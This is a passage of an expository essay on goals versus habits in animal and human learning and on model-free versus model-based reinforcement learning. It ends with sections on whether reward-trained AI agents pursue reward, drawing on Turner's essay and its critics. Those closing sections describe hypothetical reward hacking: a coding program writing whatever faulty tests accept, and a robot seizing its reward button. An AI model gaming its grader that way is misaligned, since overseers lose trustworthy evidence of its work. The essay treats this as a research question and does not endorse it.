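To separate goals from habits, some laboratories use omission schedules, in which animals lose food by responding. Goal-directed animals should stop responding under these conditions. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes an hour-long test in which a reward arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but any lever press reset the timer. Mice with limited training cut their pressing sharply. Mice with long training kept pressing at a high rate and received fewer rewards. The researchers concluded that the first group's pressing was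 goal-directed and the second group's was habitual.

An animal with no goal can also pass a test that rewards it for not pressing. After three rewarded presses, the one-number program was pressing 76% of the time. Suppose its learning stays on and it now gets a reward of 1 whenever it does not press. A press earns nothing and leaves θ unchanged. The first rewarded pause lowers θ by 0.76, and the probability of pressing falls to 0.60. The second lowers the probability to 0.45. Soon the program will hardly press at all, although it represents neither the reward nor the effect of pressing. A mouse that held off for the whole hour would collect 180 rewards, which is more than enough for this kind of learning. The devaluation test avoids the problem because it takes place in extinction, when there are no rewards to learn from.

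Failing an omission test is ambiguous too. A mouse that keeps pressing may have a strong habit that is slow to fade, or it may be drawn to the lever as a signal for food, like the pigeon to its light. It may also know that pressing delays the food but have trouble holding back. *The Role of Anterior Insular Parvalbumin GABAergic Interneurons in Impulsivity‐Related and Alcohol‐Seeking Behaviors* reports a test with almost the same design, in which poking the nose into a hole postponed a sugar pellet, and treats the result as a measure of inhibitory control and flexibility.

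Counting lever presses can also hide what an animal is doing. An animal might stop pressing a lever that signals food but still hover around it, so the count would change even though the animal was still attracted to the signal. *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible cue-directed motivation* separately scored how often animals on an omission schedule bit, grabbed, touched, sniffed and turned towards such a lever.

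### Thirsty rats that ignored sugar water

Tests can also miss a goal that an animal has. Heyes and Dickinson give an example from experiments that Dickinson and Dawson published in 1988 and 1989. Hungry rats learned one action that produced sugar solution and another that produced dry food pellets. Dickinson and Dawson then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and let them choose between the actions in an extinction test. A thirsty rat that knows what each action brings should favour the sugar solution, but these rats showed no preference.

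Other rats had the same training in the two actions, but had also tasted both the sugar solution and the pellets while thirsty, at a time when there was nothing to press or pull. In the test, these rats strongly preferred the action that had produced the sugar solution. Both groups therefore seem to have learned which action led to which food, even though the first group's behaviour suggested that the actions were habits. The first group had not learned from experience that sugar solution is especially good when one is thirsty.

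Psychologists call this incentive learning. A rat's choice depends on the value it has learned to place on an outcome in its present bodily state, and that value can differ from what its body needs. The experimenters had changed the need and assumed that the desire would change too.

Balleine found in 1992 that the result of such a test can depend on which of two responses the experimenter counts. His rats had to work a lever or chain and then push open a flap to reach the food. Some learned to do this while hungry and were tested while full, without having tried the food in that state. They worked the lever or chain as often as before but seldom opened the flap. Rats that trained while full and were tested while hungry worked it slowly but opened the flap often. An experimenter who recorded only use of the lever or chain would have concluded that both groups were insensitive to the value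 of food, while one who recorded only flap opening would have concluded that they were sensitive to it.

Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine in the evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the melons at a stall, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. Although his search was clearly not a habit, the aversion he had acquired overnight did not affect it until he met the fruit again.

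### Rats that had never needed salt

An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge at the University of Michigan seems to contradict these findings. They used rats that had never been short of salt. From time to time, a small lever came out of the wall with a sound. Eight seconds later, as the lever withdrew, a device squirted extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats hated the water and learned to avoid the lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

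Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily state of severe salt shortage. The next time the lever appeared, without salt water, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it. They had never tasted salt while in this state. These rats behaved as if they already knew that salt was good for salt shortage, whereas Dickinson and Dawson's rats had to learn that sugar solution was good for thirst.

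Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about motivation in the brain, points out that a system that learns values only from past rewards could not have produced the change, because the salt had always been repulsive. He proposes that the brain learns to predict the taste of salt, and that an older part of the brain has an innate rule for responding to this prediction. The rule makes the prediction unpleasant when the body has enough salt and attractive when it has too little, with no new learning.

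To explain why the thirsty rats did not benefit from such a rule, Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of learned prediction. One is a general estimate of how good things are about to be, which extends back over long chains of steps. The other is a prediction of a particular bodily event, such as a salty taste, which fades within seconds or after a few steps. The salt arrived just as the lever withdrew, so the specific prediction was strong and the innate rule could act on it. A rat working for sugar solution had to press, walk to the dispenser and open it before it could drink. By Byrnes's account, only the general estimate extended back to the press, and the rat had formed that estimate while hungry.

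Balleine's results fit this account well, because the rats open the flap just before eating and work the lever several steps earlier. The flap may also have smelled of food, but a 1995 follow-up found that incentive learning mattered more for distant consequences than for almost immediate ones.

The more common explanation is that approaching the salt lever is a Pavlovian response, pressing for sugar is an instrumental one, and only instrumental actions need incentive learning. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in these experiments because Pavlovian signals usually come right before the outcome. If an action brought salt into the mouth instantly, Byrnes's account predicts that a rat newly short of salt would perform it at once, while the more common one predicts that the rat would have to taste the salt first.

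The salt experiment shows that positive results can also be misleading. The rats' behaviour changed as soon as the value of the outcome did, so the gnawing would count as goal-directed if we tested only for sensitivity to value. But salt had always come whatever the rats did, and nothing suggests they gnawed the lever because they believed gnawing produced salt.

### Five failures to create habits in people

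The devaluation test has had trouble detecting habits in people. Until 2018, only one experiment had shown that long training makes people insensitive to devaluation. In that experiment, Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack, while the one-day group cut back.

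de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce such an effect. The last two copied Tricomi's procedure closely.

| Task | People | Brief training | Extended training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected one electrode |
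| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
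| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

In the coin task, each person learned some signals briefly and others at length. In the other tasks, different people received different amounts of training.

People responded to devaluation in all five experiments. In the shock task, they cut their responses by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. But extended training never made them reliably less sensitive to devaluation. The noise task came closest to a statistically significant effect, but in that task the people with the most training were no less sensitive than those with the least. In the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference to sensitivity as if it did.

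One possible reason is that these people formed no habits. Perhaps 11,000 presses over three days are too few, and de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average. Another is that they formed habits but overrode them. The devaluation test measures the net result of habitual and deliberate control, so a weak habit can produce the same score as a strong habit under firm deliberate control. The popcorn experiment offers weak evidence for this second explanation. The three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to, although the groups did not differ reliably on the questionnaire as a whole.

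Tests under time pressure support the second possibility. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hardwick and colleagues taught people four responses to four signals, in one session or over four days, and then changed the correct response for two of the signals. The people with four days of practice mistakenly gave the old response more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare, so a self-paced test would have missed these habits.

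### Devaluation that does not devalue

Pool and colleagues, working at several sites, and Gera and colleagues both repeated Tricomi's experiment and found that people were equally sensitive to devaluation after brief and long training. Most people in both training groups hardly changed their behaviour after the devaluation. Both teams suggested that longer training made no difference because the task creates habits within a day.

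Vázquez-Millán and colleagues thought that most of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full of M&Ms knows that they don't have to eat the ones they earn and that they will like M&Ms again tomorrow. In a study of smokers that they cite, people who had just smoked their fill kept working for cigarettes, which they could save for later. Participants may also have stopped eating before they were full, out of embarrassment or because they wanted to leave.

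To avoid these problems, they replaced the snacks with money. Their participants pressed keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, both of which added to a payment of up to €15. The main analysis included 107 students, of whom 55 trained for two blocks on one day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days. Before the test, a message announced a crisis and said that one of the two treasures would now reduce their money, so participants had no reason to collect it, even to save for later.

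Extra training again did not make people less sensitive to devaluation, but this time most people changed their behaviour. The sorting procedure put 71 of the 107 people in a group that responded strongly and 36 in a group that responded less, though most of the 36 also pressed somewhat less for the devalued treasure. The strongly sensitive group included 77% of the people with long training and 56% of those with brief training. If the task created habits, the percentage should have been lower after long training. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that people who knew the task better were less likely to misunderstand the message.

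The people whose pressing changed least also tended to rate the devalued treasure as less unpleasant. How well devaluation had worked on a person, judged by these ratings, correlated at 0.32 with how much that person's pressing changed. The team reanalysed the two earlier data sets using changes in how much people liked the snacks, and found correlations of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. Changes in hunger showed no such relation.

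They also found a fault in the measure used to sort people, which was:

(valued after − valued before) − (devalued after − devalued before)

Each term is a rate of pressing. Suppose one person presses 0.2 times a second for each treasure and, after devaluation, stops pressing for gold. The score is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. Another person presses 4 times a second and slows to 3 for gold, which gives a score of 1. The first person looks less sensitive, although they gave up the devalued outcome completely. In their own data, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found people whom the procedure had labelled insensitive even though they never pressed for the devalued treasure in the test.

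The study doesn't settle the matter. The correlations are modest, and participants who both rated and pressed carelessly could produce them. No comparison group ate snacks, so the switch to money, or to an explicit instruction, may have encouraged people to think about what they were doing. The team had also predicted that everyone would fall into a single sensitive group, and they didn't. But a loss of money was enough to make most people stop, so it is now hard to maintain that most people in the earlier experiments had formed habits within a day.

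Heyes and Dickinson used the thirsty rats to warn that a null result may reflect a badly chosen manipulation rather than the absence of a goal. The same warning applies to the students who had eaten their fill of M&Ms. Experimenters can partly address the problem by checking each individual, for example by offering the outcome after the test to see whether they refuse it. This check can still mislead, because an individual may seek an outcome and then refuse it, as Dickinson did when he walked to the stall to buy watermelon and found he could not eat it.

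## How can two ways of learning produce the same behaviour?

Reinforcement learning theory can explain why two rats that pressed a lever equally often in training may behave differently once the food has lost its value. An agent can keep a running record of how well an action has turned out, or it can learn what the action leads to and calculate the action's value when it chooses. While conditions stay as they were in training, both methods give the same value and favour the same action.

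### Stored values and computed values

In model-free learning, the agent keeps the running record. It stores a number, Q, for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every attempt:

Q(press) ← Q(press) + α × (r − Q(press))

As before, r is the reward and α the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. With α = 0.1, the stored value moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward, so over many presses it settles near the average reward. The value does not record where the reward came from, so a value of 4 could summarise pellets, sugar solution or points in a game.

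An action often leads to reward only after further steps. The model-free learner then uses the stored value of the next situation to estimate the rewards still to come. A rat that has to press a lever and then go to a food cup would first learn that going to the cup is good. Pressing the lever would gain value later because it leads to the cup.

In model-based learning, the agent stores what each action leads to, and calculates the value from that:

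Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + max Q(s′, a′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. r is what the agent currently expects to gain or lose on the way, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in s′, or zero if nothing more can happen. The sum covers every situation that might follow. Researchers also call this calculation tree search, because the agent follows the branches of possible futures.

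### Sixteen presses

Suppose that pressing a lever takes effort, valued at −1, and yields food worth 10 half the time. The model-based learner calculates the value of pressing as 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. The model-free learner has received a net reward of 9 on half its presses and −1 on the others, an average of 4. Assume that its stored value for pressing is also 4 when training ends. Not pressing is worth 0 to both learners, so if each takes the action with the higher value, both press every time.

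The experimenter now makes the food worthless, away from the lever, and returns the lever in an extinction test. The model-based learner recalculates 0.5 × 0 − 1 = −1 and does not press at all. The model-free learner still has a stored value of 4, so it presses. It pays the effort and gets nothing, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its value falls to 3.5. After the next press it falls to 3.05, and after n presses it is:

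−1 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ

This is still positive after 15 presses, at 0.03, but drops to −0.07 after the sixteenth, so the model-free learner presses 16 times for food it has no use for.

A model-free learner whose food had kept its value would also press 16 times, because the lever delivers nothing in the test either way. A model-based learner whose food had kept its value would have to discover that the lever no longer works. If it cut its estimated chance of food by a tenth after each failure, its value for pressing would follow the same formula, 10 × 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ − 1, and it too would stop after 16 presses. Only the model-based learner with devalued food behaves differently, so watching any of the other three slow down would not reveal how it had learned.

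### Why a brain might use both

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that goal-directed actions come from model-based learning and habits from model-free learning, and that the brain runs both in parallel. They drew on experiments in which damage to the dorsolateral striatum of a rat's brain kept lever pressing sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to a region of the prefrontal cortex instead made even moderately trained pressing insensitive.

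Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain keeps both methods, even though one can leave an animal working for worthless food, because each is more accurate in some circumstances. Tree search makes good use of scarce experience, since one discovery about the food immediately changes the value of every action that leads to it. But the calculation takes effort, and errors build up with each step. Stored values need more experience to become accurate, but the agent can then simply look them up. In their model, the brain tracks how uncertain each estimate is and acts on the more certain one.

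In the simulation, a rat had to press a lever and then enter a food cup. Early in training, tree search gave more certain estimates for both actions. After long training, the stored value controlled the lever press, which was two steps from the food, but tree search still controlled entering the cup, which was one step away. When the simulated rat had two actions for two foods, it had less experience with each, and tree search kept control of both steps. These results matched experiments in which long training made pressing a single lever insensitive to devaluation of the food, while entering the cup and choosing between two actions remained sensitive to it.

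The model is harder to reconcile with the rats described earlier that were insensitive to devaluation at first and became sensitive with more training. Tree search should be strongest when experience is scarce, so the model predicts that rats will be sensitive to devaluation early in training.

Daw, Niv and Dayan also reinterpreted the thirsty rats that had to taste sugar solution before they favoured it. In their model, the tasting reduces the uncertainty of a value already estimated by tree search, rather than teaching the rats a new one. This lets tree search control behaviour instead of the stored values. If so, rats whose model-free system has been disabled should not need the tasting, whereas on the usual account they still would.

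### Other routes to the same test result

The two methods are the ends of a range. An agent can search a few steps ahead and use stored values for everything beyond. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes another approach, in which the agent stores predictions of outcomes. In the lever example, such an agent would store "half a pellet per press" and multiply it by the current worth of a pellet. It would stop pressing as soon as the food became worthless, without searching through future steps. It could learn the prediction with the same kind of error-correcting update that model-free learners use for values.

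This agent would do worse than one using tree search if the route to the food changed. Suppose both learned, while away from the lever, that the food cup was now locked. The agent using tree search would combine this with its knowledge that pressing only puts food in the cup, and would immediately stop valuing pressing. The other agent would keep its stored prediction of half a pellet per press until it had pressed and received no food. Sensitivity to devaluation is therefore good evidence that an agent represents the outcome, but weaker evidence that it plans.

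Insensitivity to devaluation is also ambiguous. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated an agent that chose actions only by planning, with no stored action values. The agent also had to infer which set of rules currently applied, since the rules could differ between places. It learned to press a lever for pellets and then became ill after eating them. If the illness happened in different surroundings, the agent later pressed as readily as a control agent that had never connected pellets with illness, because it had inferred that pellets were harmful where it had become ill but not where the lever was.

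The simulated agent still refused pellets when they were offered without a lever. The lever was one of the agent's cues to which rules applied, and it was absent both during the illness and when the pellets were offered. A rat that behaved like this would have a goal, a plan and a mistaken belief about where pellets are safe. Psychologists, however, usually take such a refusal as proof that the aversion worked, and conclude that any continued pressing must be habit.

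### The two-step task

A devaluation test measures an animal's behaviour at one moment. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a task meant to separate the two kinds of learning on every trial. Seventeen people each made about 200 pairs of choices. They first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its usual coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other screen 30% of the time. On that screen they chose again and either won money or did not. The chances of winning drifted slowly so that there was always something to learn.

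Call the symbols A and B, and the screens they usually lead to a and b. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on screen b by a rare transition, and wins. A simple model-free learner raises the value of A, because choosing A ended in a win. A model-based learner raises the value of screen b, written V(b), and calculates:

Q(A) = 0.7 × V(a) + 0.3 × V(b)

Q(B) = 0.3 × V(a) + 0.7 × V(b)

If the win raises V(b) by 0.1, Q(A) rises by 0.03 and Q(B) by 0.07. The planner becomes more inclined to switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to screen b. After a common transition, a win makes both learners more inclined to repeat their choice, so we have to look at their choices after rare transitions to distinguish them.

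People showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw, Gershman and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones. Brain scans complicated the idea of two separate systems, because a signal in the ventral striatum that researchers had attributed to model-free learning also reflected model-based predictions. It did so more in people whose choices were more model-based.

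Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, tested whether people's learning on the task predicted their response to devaluation. They had 90 people play a version for gold and silver coins, in which every choice cost one cent. They then told them that the container for one kind of coin was full, so collecting more of those coins would earn nothing. People who had shown more model-based learning were better at holding back when only the worthless coins were on offer. The strength of their model-free learning made no detectable difference. This supports the link between model-based learning and goal-directed action, but not the proposal's other claim, that model-free learning produces habits.

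### Imitating a planner

A learner can produce the planner's pattern without planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed this by simulating a simpler version of the task. The usual transition happened 80% of the time, and there was no second choice. One screen gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped from time to time.

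One of their simulated agents treated the result of the last trial as part of its current situation, so it could face four situations when choosing: after a win on screen a, a loss on a, a win on b or a loss on b. It learned separate values for A and B in each, using the ordinary model-free rule. It ended up choosing A after a win on a or a loss on b, and B after a win on b or a loss on a.

If this agent chooses A, lands on b by a rare transition and wins, it chooses B next, as the planner would. But it has stored nothing about where A and B lead. It has four fixed responses to four cues, much like a rat that has learned to press one lever after a tone and another after a light. It looks like a planner because it remembers one trial back.

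A researcher can tell this agent from a planner by looking more than one trial back, since a planner's choices depend on several earlier trials and this agent's depend only on the last. A second agent was harder to distinguish from a planner. It kept a running estimate of which screen was currently better and had a fixed choice for each answer. Its choices resembled the planner's even over many trials, and it won about as often. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting a detailed model of each to the choices, but a researcher can do this only after thinking of the right alternative to planning.

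The original task also gives people little reason to plan. In the simulations, the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the simple model-free learner on 55.8%, against 50% for choosing at random throughout. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no benefit from planning in this task. In the simpler version, planning raised the win rate from 59.4% to 64.9%, but even the simplest model-free learner showed the planner's pattern under the standard analysis. When that learner has a strong preference, it is usually for the better symbol, and choosing the better symbol makes wins after common transitions and losses after rare ones more likely. A planner tends to repeat its choice after those trials. The model-free learner does too, but because it already strongly preferred that symbol. An extra statistical control removes this error, but Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the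 analysis of two-stage task results*, found that other small changes to the design can also make purely model-free agents look like planners.

Planners can also look partly model-free. When Hare and Feher da Silva gave people more detailed instructions in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), the participants' choices became mainly model-based, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. Someone who plans using a mistaken idea of how the symbols lead to the screens can appear to mix the two methods. The 61% weight on model-free values in the original experiment may therefore partly reflect confused planning.

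### Habits without stored values

The proposal that habits are model-free learning has rivals that agree about the behaviour and disagree about what lies behind it. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, argue that a habit grows through repetition alone. In a simple form of their rule, each press changes the strength of the pressing habit, H, by:

H ← H + α × (1 − H)

With α = 0.1, H rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27, and after 30 presses it is about 0.96. The rule does not include reward. Food matters because it gives the animal a reason to start pressing, and the pressing then builds the habit.

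In the 16-press test, each unrewarded press lowered the model-free learner's stored value. Under Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's rule, each press would instead strengthen the habit, so any decline in pressing would have to come from a goal-directed process opposing it. Their model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and to contingency, and the effects of reward schedules. It also explains why people in tasks like the two-step task tend to repeat their last choice whether or not it was rewarded.

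In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. More frequent choices during training produced stronger habits at test, and these habits were largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. So repetition can build a habit by itself, though other habits might still depend on reward.

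### Habits as action sequences

Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) propose in *Habits as action sequences* that practice joins actions into a single unit, which the agent then selects as a whole. A well-trained rat presses a lever, goes to the food cup, and returns to press again. If going to the cup and returning to the lever have become one unit, the rat gets the food partway through that unit. The rat evaluates the unit as a whole, so a change in the food's value does not affect its choice.

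A fixed sequence of actions should sometimes continue when it no longer fits, as when a monkey trained to press a series of buttons finishes the series even though its reward has already arrived. Dezfouli and colleagues looked for such slips in 15 people doing a version of the two-step task. When people repeated their first choice after a win, they also tended to repeat their second choice, even if they had landed on the other screen, where a different option might be better. They did not do this when they changed their first choice. A simple model-free learner would not make this mistake, because it would choose on each screen using the values stored for that screen.

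They also trained 20 rats until each had earned sugar solution about 450 times, then gave half of them an aversion to it. In a ten-minute extinction test, where pressing earned no sugar, the two groups pressed equally often for the first five minutes. In the last five, the rats with the aversion pressed less. Stored values alone would not produce this difference, because the model-free learner in the lever example slows down at the same rate whether or not its food has been devalued. Dezfouli and colleagues think the rats stopped performing their actions as sequences once speed no longer brought more sugar. They accept that the absence of food may instead have acted as a change of context or made the situation seem less predictable. Daw, Niv and Dayan's model would also shift control to tree search when conditions change unexpectedly.

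These accounts differ on what a rat is pursuing when it keeps pressing after the food has been devalued. If repetition alone drives its pressing, the rat isn't pressing to get food. If it has chosen a whole sequence of actions because similar sequences have led to food, it may still be pursuing food but acting on outdated information.

### How well simple models fit people

Most of these comparisons use the simplest form of stored value, a single number that changes a little after each reward. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, tested how well this describes people. They analysed more than 600,000 choices by 862 people, who repeatedly picked one of four options and received between 1 and 100 points each time. The payoffs drifted over time.

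The best simple model found, which also allowed for forgetting and for a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to. Guessing would get 25%. Replacing its equations with small neural networks, which could learn any formula that used the same information, raised accuracy only to 60.8%, so the form of the equations was not what limited accuracy. Letting the networks take the values of the other options into account raised it to 65.4%. Adding a separate, flexible memory of past rewards and choices raised it to 68.3%, as high as an unrestricted network's.

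In the data, people who had picked the same option twice were more likely to stay with it if its payoff had risen than if it had fallen. The simple model did the opposite because it uses a running average of payoffs. For a given latest payoff, a rise means that the earlier payoff was lower, which lowers the average.

Because each choice has an immediate outcome, the task doesn't require planning, and the result shows only that people remember more about past rewards than a running average. This makes it more plausible that some people in the two-step task use the last outcome as a cue, like Akam and colleagues' simulated agent. A researcher who considers only planning and simple stored values would count these people as planners.

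### The training algorithm and the trained agent

Many artificial agents learn by model-free algorithms. The one-number program described earlier is one of them, and it can have only habits and no goals because it has nowhere to keep a prediction of what pressing leads to. The same may not be true of every agent trained this way.

A model-free algorithm determines how rewards change a large network's connections, but it does not limit the network to looking up stored values. If working out the consequences of moves in advance brings more reward, training will tend to strengthen the connections that do this, even though the algorithm itself contains no model of the environment.

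Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that a network trained by a model-free method had learned to plan. The network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and careless moves can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

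Bush and colleagues tested whether they could read concepts useful for planning from the network's internal activity, then examined how plans formed there. To check whether the network used these plans, they altered the activity directly, and the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans emerged in training at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computing time when choosing its moves, as expected of a planner. The planning process resembled a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the solution at the same time.

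This agent clearly has more than a set of habits, but that doesn't establish that it has a goal in the working sense. A network could plan new routes for every puzzle and still have no way to detect that putting boxes on the marked squares had become worthless, so it would keep planning to put them there.

The label "model-based" can also mislead. Suppose a designer has a model-based program calculate that pressing the lever is worth 4, then saves only the instruction to press whenever the lever is in view and deletes the rest. The saved program came from a model-based algorithm, but it would keep pressing indefinitely even if the food became worthless.

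## Does an agent trained on reward come to pursue reward?

A network that has learned to plan could be planning toward many different goals, and the reward that trained it is an obvious candidate. Researchers disagree about whether trained agents pursue reward, which depends on what training produces. The reward hypothesis, introduced earlier, is about which goals a sum of rewards can express, a separate question that mathematics can largely settle.

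### Which goals a reward can express

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Since chance affects what happens, the preferences also cover gambles between histories.

Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Given any two gambles, the agent must prefer one or consider them equally good, and its preferences must not be circular. If it prefers an apple to a banana, it must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. If it ranks the banana between the apple and the chocolate, some weighting of the coin must make a toss for the apple or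 the chocolate exactly as good to it as the banana.

These conditions already exclude some goals. A person may find that justice and mercy can't be ranked, which differs from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that expressing a goal as a reward rules out values that can't be compared or measured on a common scale.

If preferences meet the four conditions, a number for each history, its utility, can represent them. The reward for a step could then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But an agent might have to remember its whole history to compute this. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. For a Markov reward to work, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition: adding the same step t to the front of two histories must multiply the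 difference in utility between them by a fixed amount, γ(t), between 0 and 1. They proved that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if its utilities follow this formula:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here h is the rest of the history, and an empty history has a utility of 0.

A simple goal can fail the fifth condition. Suppose an animal wants one pellet and one drink, in either order, and gains nothing from a second helping of either. A pellet or a drink alone is worth 1, so r(pellet) = r(drink) = 1. Two pellets are also worth 1, so 1 + γ(pellet) × 1 = 1, and γ(pellet) must be 0. But a pellet followed by a drink is worth 2, so γ(pellet) must be 1. No Markov reward can express this goal unless the animal's observations include a record of what it has already had, so that a first and a second pellet count as different steps. Abel and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *On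 the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, although efficient algorithms can check whether a task has one and, if so, construct it.

The hypothesis therefore holds for a large but limited class of goals, and it doesn't predict what any agent will want after training. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between the agent's preferences and its designer's. A designer could write a reward that perfectly expresses a wish for boxes on marked squares, and the trained network could still prefer something else. Even if some reward function described the network's preferences, that function might not be the one used in training.

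### Turner's argument that reward is not the aim

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, makes the best-known case against the claim that trained agents want reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it collects a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally.

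Turner notes that reward in training makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. For example, someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the first bite triggers reward in the brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, or that a slice in front of a hungry person is worth picking up. Because these thoughts are about pizza and friends, the person becomes keener on going out for pizza but not on reward. If they had been thinking about how pizza would activate their reward circuitry, learning would have strengthened that thought too. Turner accepts that agents could come to optimise for reward this way, but he thinks they are unlikely to start the process.

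He then considers a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Later, the robot becomes clever enough to understand that pressing the button reinforces whatever behaviour came just before. It could seize the button, but its training has made it care about getting rubbish into the bin, and it can predict that pressing the button would make it care about pressing buttons instead. Less rubbish would then reach the bin, so pressing the button is a bad plan by the robot's own standards.

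Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not produce reward optimisers, since evolution selected people for passing on their genes and few people make this their main aim. Training also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches an exit, and the exit is the only red object, training favours seeking exits or red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

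Theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, some learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that these conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If an agent never tries tampering with its reward, it is never rewarded for doing so.

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, the family that includes the one-number program. The essay already had other qualifications. Turner expected clever agents to have some weaker interest in reward. He also noted that varied training might strengthen thoughts about reward, since they could help with both mazes and sonnets, while skill at mazes would help only with mazes. He hadn't analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text.

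### When the grader makes mistakes

Critics objected that completing a task and getting the reward are rarely exactly the same. Suppose a program learns to write code on 100 tasks graded by automatic tests, and on ten of them a faulty test rejects the correct answer. A program that tries to write correct code gets the reward on 90 tasks, while one that works out what the tests will accept gets it on all 100. If a system understands its training, aiming for reward earns it more reward, so training should strengthen that tendency.

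On Turner's account, the program has to think about reward at some point before training can strengthen the thought. Critics answered that training often creates abilities that were absent at the start. A language model, for example, begins as random numbers and ends up tracking the meanings of words. Turner agreed that training can do this, but he expected the new abilities to use information that helps the agent choose. In a maze, walls and exits help an agent decide whether to turn left or right, whereas the memory location that stores its reward does not. This argument works less well for the faulty tests than for the maze, because the program needs information about the grader to choose an answer that will pass.

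The critics also thought the comparison with people was weak evidence. Human brains may do much besides learning from reward, so people's lack of interest in their own reward signals may not carry over to a program that learned mainly from reward.

In December 2025, Turner reassessed his argument. He still held that reward isn't by definition what an agent aims for, and that reward functions in realistic training don't represent goals. But he withdrew one of his reasons for doubting that agents would come to seek reward. He had thought that an agent would form other aims long before it had any concept of reward, as people grow to value their friends before they learn about the brain's reward system. Language models, however, have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training may strengthen thoughts about it that they already have. They have also read that clever AI systems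 pursue reward, and might come to do the same. Developers could probably also train a model deliberately to put reward first, and more easily than Turner had expected in 2022.

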